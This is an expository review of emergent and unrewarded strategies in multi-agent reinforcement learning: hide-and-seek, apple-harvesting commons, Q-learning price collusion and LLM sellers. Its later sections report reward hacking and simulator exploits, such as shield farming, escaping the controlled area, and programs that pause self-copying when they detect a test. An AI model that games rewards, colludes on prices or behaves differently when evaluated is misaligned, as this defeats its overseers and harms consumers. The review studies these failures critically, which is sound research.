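| Throughout the game | 140 billion | They stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

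These changes test what would happen if somebody tried to stop the trapping, though Baker's group don't describe them that way. A designer who disliked the trap might extend the penalty to the preparation phase, because hiders have to go near the wall to build the trap. The hiders would then use a box as a pole. The extended penalty made the strategy harder to learn and changed how the hiders carried it out, but confining the seekers was still the best way to save the food.

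Delaying the trap might be worse than having no effect on it. If the designer extended the penalty and trained for 100 billion samples, well past the point where the trap first appeared, there would be no trap and the patch would seem to have worked, but the trap would return at about 140 billion samples.

Such penalties target something that accompanies the strategy but don't remove the strategy's advantage. Making the seekers immovable during the preparation phase would be a more direct fix. The researchers don't report testing this, and it might not have been enough either, because the hiders could perhaps have boxed the seekers in where they stood.

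This evidence comes from one game with three settings, and the paper doesn't state how many runs each figure is based on. It is still unusually good evidence about whether the designers anticipated the behavior, because they wrote down what they expected and then reported something different.

### Rewarding novelty instead

All these versions depend on competition. Baker and colleagues compared it with the main alternative for training agents without a specified task, which is to reward them for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest form, the program counts how often the agent has been in each situation $S$ and pays

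$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

where $N(S)$ is the count. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers confined the starting positions to a quarter of the arena, so that these agents would have more unfamiliar ground to explore.

The outcome depended on how the researchers defined a situation. When they defined it by the positions of the boxes alone, a single agent learned to navigate and moved the boxes a great deal. When they added each box's rotation and velocity, the agent moved the boxes much less. Box movement was also much lower when the definition included everything that one to three agents could observe.

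The number of possible situations probably explains this. The program sorts each number into 30 bins. The position of one box is two numbers, which gives 900 possible situations, and the agent has to move the box to reach a new one. Adding one angle and two components of velocity gives $30^5$, or about 24 million. The full set of observations also includes the agent's own position and its sensor readings, so almost any movement produces a new situation, and the agent can collect its reward without touching a box.

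The designer can fix this by having the program count only box positions, but that means deciding in advance that boxes are the interesting part of the environment. Competition doesn't require that decision. In hide-and-seek, for example, boxes matter because moving them changes who sees whom.

The group also tried *random network distillation*, which trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The agent's reward is the prediction error, which tends to be large in unfamiliar situations. When the agents could observe everything, this method worked slightly better than counting.

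The test measures how far agents and boxes move, which Baker's group call a proxy for meaningful interaction. This is a weakness, because an agent that pushed boxes around aimlessly would score well. The designers of hide-and-seek also made many decisions by hand, such as adding locks and a preparation phase. The comparison supports the narrow claim that competition led agents to the useful objects in this arena without further help, while rewards for novelty did not.

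### One goal and no rival that learns

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative to relying on competition or novelty, which is to train a team by giving it a single description of the outcome it should bring about. The main tests were battles in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, where the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. The agents received no points for doing damage or for trying anything new.

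The method trains two networks. One turns an agent's observation $o$ and action $a$ into a list of numbers $\phi(o,a)$, and the other turns an outcome $g$ into a list $\psi(g)$ of the same length. The program then scores how well they match:

$$f(o,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$$

Training raises the score for outcomes that the team reached after that action, and lowers it for outcomes drawn at random from other moments. After enough training, $e^{f}$ is proportional to the discounted probability of reaching $g$ later. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal, which here is zero enemy health.

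This can work before the team has won a single battle, because every battle has some outcome to learn from. Suppose shooting at an enemy reduces the total health from 300 to 250. The networks learn that shooting tends to precede lower totals. If they generalize this pattern to totals they have never seen, they will also associate shooting with getting closer to zero, and the agents will shoot more.

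In a battle where each side had both long-range and close-combat units, the agents at first fled to the edge of the map and died there, but later learned to stand still and shoot. By 2 million steps they had gone through several distinct strategies without winning once. At 4 million steps they were combining their fire on one target and *kiting*, which means attacking while backing away from a pursuer. By 8 million, different types of unit had taken on different roles, even though all the agents shared one set of weights.

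Nimonkar and colleagues compared the new method with two standard methods that received a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. In four of the five battle set-ups, only the new method won at all. In the fifth, it won almost three times as often as the better standard method. The researchers also watched one of the standard methods as it trained, and it kept behaving more or less at random.

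That comparison somewhat favors the new method. Its designers defined the goal in terms of enemy health, which falls gradually, so even a lost battle provides information about progress, while a reward for winning provides none. The researchers do report in an appendix that the method is not overly sensitive to how narrowly they define the goal, and they don't claim that it beats well-designed rewards.

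The claim that competition needs less guidance than novelty still stands, but competition is not the only way to produce a succession of strategies that nobody rewarded. Only one team learns in the StarCraft task, so the agents face no rival whose behaviour keeps changing, yet they still pass through fleeing, standing and kiting before they win. These strategies are much easier to anticipate than box surfing, since StarCraft players already had names for kiting and focused fire.

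### What other groups reproduced

The most literal attempt to repeat the experiment is by Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. Their agents are flying drones, which don't need ramps, so the arena instead has doors and windows that the hiders can close with movable props. The group reports that seekers learned to chase, and hiders learned to run away and later to shut themselves in.

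Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, and present their version as far more efficient. But the 25 million are complete games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps, so the real difference is around 2,600-fold. Their comparison of batch sizes has the same problem. They compare their 3,072 steps with the original's 64,000, but those are chunks of 10 steps, or 640,000 steps in total.

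The gap is that large mostly because the task is easier. The hiders receive a reward for each door or window they close, so closing one is no longer just a means to another reward. They also train on four levels of increasing difficulty. The shelters at 2.3 million steps appeared on the easiest level, and the hiders reached the hardest level only after more than 15 million steps. After 3.3 million steps of training without these levels, the hiders had learned only to run away.

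The experiment therefore reproduces behavior that looks like the first two stages, but not the main finding that agents build shelters without being rewarded for building them. Kamal and colleagues also claim a version of ramp use because their seekers learned to fly through windows, which gets them past a barrier but involves no tool.

Their agents did exploit flaws in the simulator, as OpenAI's had, though the simulator and the flaws were different. Fast-moving seekers sometimes passed through walls, and hiders stayed in corners of the arena to avoid the penalty for being hit.

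*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) was concurrent with OpenAI's work and was not a replication. The hider learns from images of what is in front of it. The seeker follows a fixed script, heading for the hider or the place where it last saw the hider, and otherwise patrolling. There are obstacles to hide behind but nothing to grab or move. The hider earns 0.001 for each step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker catches it.

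This experiment adds controlled changes to the hider's abilities. At its normal speed, slightly faster than the seeker, the hider mostly turned and ran, and it survived to the end of 45% of the test games. When Chen's group made it slower than the seeker, it spent more of its time out of sight with an obstacle in front of it. They conclude that a hider that can't rely on speed learns to use its surroundings.

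This fits the order of events at OpenAI, where hiders began to build after running stopped working well. But a disadvantage can push an agent towards using its environment without making it good at doing so. The slow hider survived only about one game in a hundred, and lasted 73 steps on average, compared with 46 for an untrained one.

Another change is relevant to the usual advice to reward the goal and not the means. Chen and colleagues gave some hiders an extra reward of 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's view and subtracted 0.001 for each step in view. These hiders survived only 19% of their games, even though staying out of sight seems an obvious way to avoid being caught. They may have given up good escape routes to stay hidden. The figures appear to come from one trained policy for each version, so the size of the difference may be partly luck.

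The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses a different kind of learner, OpenAI's large general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. It receives video frames of the arena and acts by writing short programs. The model's weights don't change, but after each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review what happened and write lessons into a collection of notes, which they receive at the start of the next round.

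One hider plays one seeker, and the hider finishes its preparations before the seeker starts. By round 4, after at most 20 games, the hiders were moving panels to block entrances, which took 25 million games in the original. By round 10, after at most 50 games, the seekers were carrying ramps to the walls and climbing over, which took 100 million games in the original. One seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

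The abstract of the *AgentGarten* report presents this as a large gain in efficiency, but the body warns against reading the numbers as a ratio. OpenAI's agents started with random weights and had to discover that objects block the view, whereas Astra already knew about walls, ramps and hiding and had to learn how to handle them in this arena.

OpenAI's experiment is famous, so the model's training data very likely included descriptions of hiders that build forts and seekers that use ramps. The model may have drawn on those descriptions, but Chi and colleagues don't test whether it did. They print their agents' instructions for four other environments but not for hide-and-seek, so readers can't check whether the hide-and-seek instructions mentioned ramps or shelters. They also describe only one run and don't report how often either strategy succeeded.

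The result shows that agents can arrive at the same two strategies, in the same order, without any reward-driven change to their weights. The agents' general knowledge probably makes such strategies easier to foresee, since a designer can ask what a person would try. Its effect on strategies like box surfing is less clear. An agent that relies on everyday experience of crates might never try box surfing, and fifty games are far too few to find out.

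None of these three groups reports box surfing or the ramp defence that came before it. Two of them could hardly have seen surfing, since Kamal's drones have no use for ramps and Chen's hider has nothing to grab. In OpenAI's work, surfing also appeared when each agent had separate weights and in both one-against-one versions with random walls, so it did not depend on a single configuration. Baker and colleagues released the code for their environments, so another group could attempt a direct repeat.

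## Games over shared resources and prices

Hide-and-seek is so complex that it is hard to tell which condition a strategy depends on. In simpler games, researchers can change one setting, such as how fast food grows back, and see whether an unrewarded behaviour appears or disappears.

### Tagging a rival for its apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits *tag* the other agent, which removes it from play for a while. Tagging does not directly change either agent's reward, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

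The researchers varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired, relative to the time both were in play. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

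An example with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose one apple grows back every four steps and the agents share the apples equally. An agent that removes its rival for 100 steps gets about 12 extra apples, which easily makes up for the time spent aiming. If it removes the rival for 10 steps, it gets about one extra apple. If apples grow back faster than a single agent can pick them, it gains nothing by removing the rival, however long the rival is gone.

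The agents learned by *Q-learning*. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Firing earns 0, but when apples are scarce, it leads to a situation with a higher estimated value. The update therefore raises the estimate for firing, as it did for bolting the storeroom door.

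Leibo's group also varied how much the agents discounted future rewards. Agents that discounted less tagged more, probably because the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. When apples were very abundant, even these agents didn't learn to tag.

Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more. Leibo and colleagues explain that tagging requires an agent to aim at a moving target, whereas it can pick apples almost without regard to its rival. A designer who tested small networks first would therefore underestimate how much larger ones would tag. Similarly, a pilot run of hide-and-seek with small batches would have missed ramp defence.

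In the group's second game, Wolfpack, larger networks made the agents more cooperative, so more capable agents are not generally more aggressive. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Staying close to the other wolf earns nothing by itself. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for joint captures or widened the distance. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. In both games, a larger network seems to help with whichever behaviour requires an agent to take account of the other.

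### A commons that fighting preserved

The apples in Gathering always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, removed that guarantee. In their commons game, the chance that an apple reappears depends on how many other apples lie within two squares of the spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth at each step |
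|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A spot in a healthy patch refills after about 10 steps on average, and one in a thin patch after about 100. If the agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but all of them share the damage. Agents can again tag one another with a beam, and here one hit removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, tagging does not directly change any agent's reward.

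An agent alone on a map learned to harvest apples without depleting them. Groups went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and picked the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total harvest was close to its peak. The agents quickly stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit.

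Then the agents became so good at harvesting that, between about episodes 900 and 1,500, they stripped the map too fast for it to recover. In a typical episode from this period, no apples were left after about 500 steps. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random.

Tagging came back at around episode 1,500. Agents first learned to tag when apples were very scarce, to stop a rival from taking an apple they could have taken themselves. As training went on, they also learned to tag when apples were more and more plentiful. Meanwhile, the apples began to last through the whole episode, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

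Fighting helped because a tagged agent can't harvest. If every agent spends 25 of every 100 steps out of play, for example, twelve agents put as much pressure on the apples as nine would. Patches then stay dense enough to refill quickly. To check this, Perolat's group repeated the experiment without the beam. The agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their harvest was much less sustainable.

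Agents learned to tag because tagging got them more apples individually, and the recovery of the stock was a side effect. Perolat and colleagues also estimated what would happen if agents could choose between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. By episode 3,000, tagging gave an individual agent a higher return whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to tag. The average return was highest when seven agents refrained, so although tagging helped the stock recover, the agents tagged more than was best for the group.

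As with box surfing, an early look would have misled an observer, because by episode 800 the agents had tried the beam and given it up. Afterwards the agents learned to harvest better, which left fewer apples, though the rules and the reward stayed the same.

In another test, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to patrol a small territory and drive the others away. It roamed over less of the map than they did and still collected more apples. The other eleven exhausted most of the area open to them, while the tagging agent generally kept a healthy stock inside its territory. The researchers had not rewarded holding territory or conserving apples, but once an agent could keep others out, it alone benefited from leaving some apples unpicked.

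This result is easy to get when only one agent has a weapon. When all twelve agents could tag, the outcome depended on the map's walls. On maps divided into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out took a large share of the harvest for a long time. On one of these maps, where some regions were richer than others, the rest never caught up. With more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

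In both apple games, agents learned to disable competitors, as the hiders did when they walled the seekers into a corner to protect the food.

### Cleaners and eaters

In the game Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the dirt stays below a threshold, so somebody has to clean it. Agents earn reward for eating apples but not for cleaning.

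Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained small language models to play a game in which agents collect apples and clean up dirt. The agents shared one model with fixed weights, and training adjusted a small set of extra weights private to each agent. At each decision, the model received a description of the agent's surroundings and chose from a menu of feasible actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. Ordinary code then carried out the choice. The agents collected no apples without training and averaged about 93 per 150-step episode after it.

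The agents also divided the work without being assigned roles. Three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. The three eaters' combined total of about 175 apples is nearly twice the average, so these counts may come from an unusually good run or a longer episode.

The split required private weights. When all seven agents shared one set of extra weights, they behaved alike and averaged 0.1 apples. The split also depended on the agents choosing their actions from a list. When Mao and Perrault had them write out their actions freely instead, all seven ate, even with private weights.

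The agents discovered only the division of labour for themselves. "Clean dirt" was already one of their available actions, and every agent was rewarded for the total number of apples the team ate, so a cleaner benefited indirectly from its work. Mao and Perrault checked the exact roles in only one training run.

They also trained agents on Commons Harvest, a relative of Perolat's game with six patches of apples. Untrained agents destroyed all six patches about halfway through the episode. Trained ones kept two or three alive to the end, because roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. Like tagging, this protects the apples by reducing the number of harvesters. Agents with a shared reward lose nothing when a teammate eats, which may be why they could do this without conflict.

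### Sellers that punish price cuts

Competing sellers face a similar problem. Together they earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied how Q-learning programs set prices when each program's only reward is its own profit.

In the basic version, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, they each choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each program sees only the two prices from the previous period. There are $15 \times 15 = 225$ situations and 15 prices to choose from in each, so a program has to learn 3,375 values of $Q$. The programs can't communicate and start with no knowledge of the market. They choose at random at first and experiment less over time. A run ends when neither program has changed its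 preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, and the researchers did 1,000 runs for each setting.

If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge a little over 1.9. The researchers measured where the profits ended up between these two cases:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. A $\Delta$ of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%, and it was 85% in the setting studied most closely.

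High prices alone don't prove that the programs learned to collude, because the programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. In economics, collusion requires an arrangement that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier simulations in which sellers kept prices even higher, although these sellers had no memory and no concern for the future and so had no way to sustain collusion.

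The group therefore waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one of them to cut its price. In many runs both sellers had settled at 1.78. The prices below come from the paper, but the size of the cut and the profits follow from the model's standard demand formula.

1. Both sellers charge 1.78, and each earns about 0.32 per period.
2. The researchers make seller A charge about 1.60 for one period, which is the most profitable reply to 1.78. A earns about 0.35, and seller B's profit falls to about 0.23.
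3. Both programs now choose freely again. B cuts its price by about 13%, to 1.54. A also charges a low price, on average just above B's. Each earns about 0.25.
4. Both raise their prices in stages. In most cases they are back where they started after five to seven periods.

Seller A gains 0.03 from the cut but loses 0.07 in the next period, and the price war continues after that. A forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

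When A lowered its price in the third step, it had not yet suffered any punishment, because B's price was still high in the period before. Lowering the price makes sense only if A's learned values already reflect the price war that follows a cut.

The unrewarded means here is restraint from undercutting, which is less obvious than tagging because the sellers earn profit in every period. Charging 1.78 always earns less in the current period than undercutting would, and it earns more overall only because of how the other seller responds later.

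When the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment work, the high profits nearly vanished. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and their profits ended up close to the competitive level. So did the profits of programs that gave little weight to future rewards. When a reward one period away counted for only 35% of its value, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price to one of the 15 permitted prices. Below 35%, $\Delta$ rose again slightly, probably because lowering the weight on future rewards also disturbs learning.

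### Long training and simple markets

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at five minutes a period. No company would let a program experiment with its prices for that long. The market was also simple, with identical sellers and steady demand.

Calvano's group raise these problems themselves and give several replies. Profits began to rise well before learning finished. Companies can also train programs in simulation first, though this helps less than it does in chess, because sellers have to coordinate with one particular opponent. When the researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners, $\Delta$ fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which is still most of a year on the five-minute scale. The group point out that prices change much faster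 in financial markets and that more efficient learning programs exist, but they tested neither.

They did test more complicated markets, changing one feature at a time:

| Market | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
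| One seller entering and leaving at random | Under 60% |

The objection about simplicity therefore has a better answer than the objection about time. Even so, real markets combine these complications. When sellers came and went, punishments became mild and price cuts were often profitable. According to the review of earlier work in *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of such high prices also depends on the timing of price changes and on what sellers can observe. In an article for competition lawyers, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is "still difficult to assess".

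### Petrol stations and language models

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where every petrol station must report its price changes to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these records from 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

Stations don't disclose when they start to use such software, so the group inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that affect profits, for instance by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the group predicted each station's adoption from how many stations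 of the same brand had adopted, since a brand's head office is unlikely to base its decision on one station's circumstances.

Stations with no competitor in their postcode gained nothing significant from adopting the software. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, if both did. Better demand forecasting should have also helped stations without competitors, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

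The timing also resembles that in the simulations. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. By then each station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

The evidence is still indirect. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so outsiders cannot tell whether these programs learned by trial and error. The group say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company. They also cite theoretical work in which algorithms raise prices without collusion, or because several of them make the same mistake. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 2020 version of the study put the rise at 28%. Clark and Ershov, two members of the group,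 write elsewhere only that adoption "may have softened competition".

Researchers have begun to use language models as sellers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine of them in simulated markets with two and three sellers, and report models that kept prices above the competitive level. This weakens the objection about time, because a model that starts with general knowledge of business does not need hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error. But a language model was probably also trained on text about cartels and price wars, so high prices in these tests are weaker evidence that sellers discover collusion for themselves.

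### What economists had predicted

Economists had predictions for these games before any of the agents were trained, so we can check how much of the agents' behaviour was foreseeable.

For the commons game, theory predicts that each user will keep taking more as long as its own gain exceeds its share of the damage. The agents did this once they had learned to harvest well. Theory also predicts that an owner who can exclude others will conserve the resource, as the lone tagging agent did. But Perolat's group write that the standard methods of game theory can't make predictions for games with this much detail in space and time. They learned by running the game that fighting would restore the stock.

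Theory was less useful for telling Gathering and Wolfpack apart. Economists usually reduce such situations to a single choice between cooperating and defecting, with four payoffs. $R$ is the payoff when both players cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. In a social dilemma, $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$. Players must also be tempted to defect, either by greed ($T > R$) or by fear ($P > S$). If both apply, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

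Leibo's group estimated these payoffs by matching peaceful policies against aggressive ones. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, as were some versions of Wolfpack. A theorist with only the payoffs would treat these cases as the same game. But the payoffs don't include how hard each behaviour is to learn, so they can't be used to predict that larger networks would increase conflict in Gathering and reduce it in Wolfpack.

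The theory of repeated games correctly predicted that collusion on prices requires memory and patience and becomes harder with more sellers. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion to around 2015, five years before Calvano's group published their simulations. One early paper argued that collusion was inevitable, but only if each program could periodically read its rivals' strategies.

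However, competitive prices are also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and no general theorem shows which outcome several Q-learning programs will reach. In the first version of the German study, Assad and colleagues call theoretical predictions about pricing software "ambiguous and conflicting".

Theory also gave little guidance about the form of the punishment. Many textbook models use a "grim trigger", in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano's programs never learned it, and learned punishments that end after a few periods instead. While the programs were still experimenting, one would sooner or later have cut its price by accident, and a grim trigger would then have trapped both in a long price war.

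## Case reports of agents exploiting rules and simulators

Calvano's group could repeat their market simulation 1,000 times and count how often a price cut was profitable. Most of what researchers know about exploits comes from case reports, a weaker kind of evidence in which someone trains agents, notices odd behavior and describes it. A case report is often the only record of a strategy that the designers patched before publishing anything.

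### Three more exploits from hide-and-seek

According to the technology news site Packt Hub, OpenAI's announcement of the hide-and-seek project described four behaviours that had surprised the team. Only box surfing is among the six strategies. In the other three, hiders ran away endlessly, hiders removed ramps from the arena, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories from across machine learning, reconstructs the order of events. In early versions of the game, the arena had no edge. Hiders learned to grab a wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards for the rest of the game. They had a head start, so the seekers never caught up. The researchers then closed off the arena with walls and added the penalty for leaving the play area. Training produced forts, ramp use and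 eventually box surfing only after these changes.

Without this repair, the six strategies might never have appeared. Hiders that can outrun every seeker don't need forts, and seekers don't need ramps if there are no forts to climb into. When an exploit works well enough, agents are under no pressure to find other strategies, including other exploits, so repairing it may lead them to find another.

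The accounts disagree on details. In Packt Hub's version, the hiders run off with a box, but only in rare cases, while Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win. Both could be true if the hiders learned the trick in only a few training runs but always won with it in those runs. Dharna and colleagues also guess that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the new walls. But Baker and colleagues describe some arenas with no outer wall, where the penalty was the only boundary. Part of the 2026 account comes from Jeff Clune, who co-authored the collection and commented on the hide-and-seek paper before publication but wasn't one of its authors.

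In the second exploit, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This probably worked because physics engines calculate movement in small time steps and often let solid bodies overlap slightly before pushing them apart. A hard push into a corner, where two walls push back from different directions, could force the ramp in so far that it comes out the other side.

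For the hiders, removing both ramps is better than locking them, because seekers can still use a locked ramp to start surfing.

Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI post reproduced in Tech Monitor (2019). Tech Monitor adds that this let them see the hiders from above. Dharna and colleagues do not mention this exploit, and none of these accounts gives its date or frequency.

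### What the designer didn't know

Dharna's group divide their exploits into those that rely on a flawed reward and those that rely on a gap in the environment. This tells a designer what to repair, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. To judge what a designer could have foreseen, it is more useful to sort the cases by what the designer didn't know:

- An *overlooked legal move* uses rules that work as the designer intended. The designer knew the rules and missed one of their consequences.
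- A *rule gap* is a condition that the designer took for granted and never wrote down, either in the environment or in the scoring.
- An *engine error* is a wrong calculation by the software that simulates the world. The rules may be complete, but the software doesn't carry them out.

Only strategies that use a gap in the rules or an error in the engine are exploits in the strict sense, so an overlooked legal move does not count, even if it is surprising.

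The hiders that walled the seekers into a corner to protect the food made a legal move of this sort. Another case, with more players, comes from Meta's program Diplodocus. It plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players compete for territory by moving armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and may not talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, described Diplodocus's games for the 2026 collection.

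When playing Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets, which are of little use in defence, and left its border with France weak. Most of the French players could have attacked but didn't, because a German fleet was no threat to them. When playing England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra says people learn to avoid such all-or-nothing openings as they gain experience.

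Libratus, a poker program, likewise made bets of around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls that many top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. The experts in both games knew all the legal moves and had years of practice. Knowing every possible action is therefore not enough to predict which strategies an agent will find, even in a board game.

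### Gaps in the scoring and at the border

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that exploited a gap in his rules. He wanted creatures that walked quickly, so his program selected those whose centre of mass had the highest horizontal speed. It produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and others, made the story well known, and Dharna and colleagues retell it.

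The creatures were tall because a taller body moves sideways faster, on average, as it falls. When a rigid pole of height $h$ topples without sliding, its centre of mass moves sideways by $h/2$. The fall takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, so the average speed also grows as $\sqrt{h}$, and a creature four times as tall scores twice as much. The scoring rule omitted the intended condition that the creature should still be able to move after falling.

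The falling creatures had no rivals and were not trained with reinforcement learning, which shows that a search for high scores is enough to exploit a gap in the rules. Sims also evolved creatures that competed with one another, and Baker and colleagues place their own work in that tradition.

Learning agents exploited the reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit on one side is a separate agent. The designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shield. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, reports that against a type of enemy whose shield grows back, the agents learned to shoot the shield down, let it recover and shoot it down again. If such an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, killing it outright earns 150, while removing its shield ten times earns 500. Holding fire is an instrumental strategy because it earns nothing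 at the time but lets the agents earn more later, although it serves a reward that the designers had set badly.

The same project had trouble even without the extra rewards for damage. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that the agents' reward was rising and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the games, they found that the agents were leaving the area where the learned policy controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in program took over the units and played well enough to win. The researchers had set the border without considering what would control the units beyond it. They fixed the border so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

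In other cases the gap lies in an assumption about how the learners relate to one another. PAIRED is a training method with three of them. An adversary sets tasks for two players, the protagonist and the antagonist, and earns

$$\text{score} = U_{\text{antagonist}} - U_{\text{protagonist}}$$

where $U$ is the total reward a player collects. The antagonist earns the same score, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The purpose is to generate tasks that are possible, since the antagonist succeeds at them, but that the protagonist has yet to master.

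In one robotics experiment, the adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joint while a player was moving. It applied much stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the adversary's score, which was the antagonist's result minus the protagonist's. To use invented numbers, a fair task might yield 60 for the antagonist and 50 for the protagonist, for a score of 10, while helping the antagonist and hindering the protagonist might yield 90 and 5, for a score of 85. The method assumes that both players face the same task, but nothing enforced this once the adversary could act during play. The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the players apart. The two may have come to move differently, which would have let the adversary identify them from the robot's position.

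In a biological simulation from 2001, also in the 2018 collection, Claus Wilke and colleagues similarly assumed that self-copying computer programs would behave in a test as they did elsewhere. They wanted to block mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster, so they tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the surviving programs stopped copying whenever they received the test's characteristic inputs.

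### Where box surfing belongs

Removing ramps through the wall exploits an engine error, since no rule of the game lets solid objects pass through each other. In another case, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to simulate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the simulation. The player learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting fireballs or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither strategy works in the real game. The player also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which made the simulator's errors easier to exploit.

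Box surfing exploits a gap in the rules. OpenAI's explanation at the time points to the move action, which also works off the ground because the designers did not require an agent to have something to push against. The physics engine, MuJoCo, computed the result correctly. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI encouraged this reading in its announcement, which The Sociable reproduced, by saying that agents had ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

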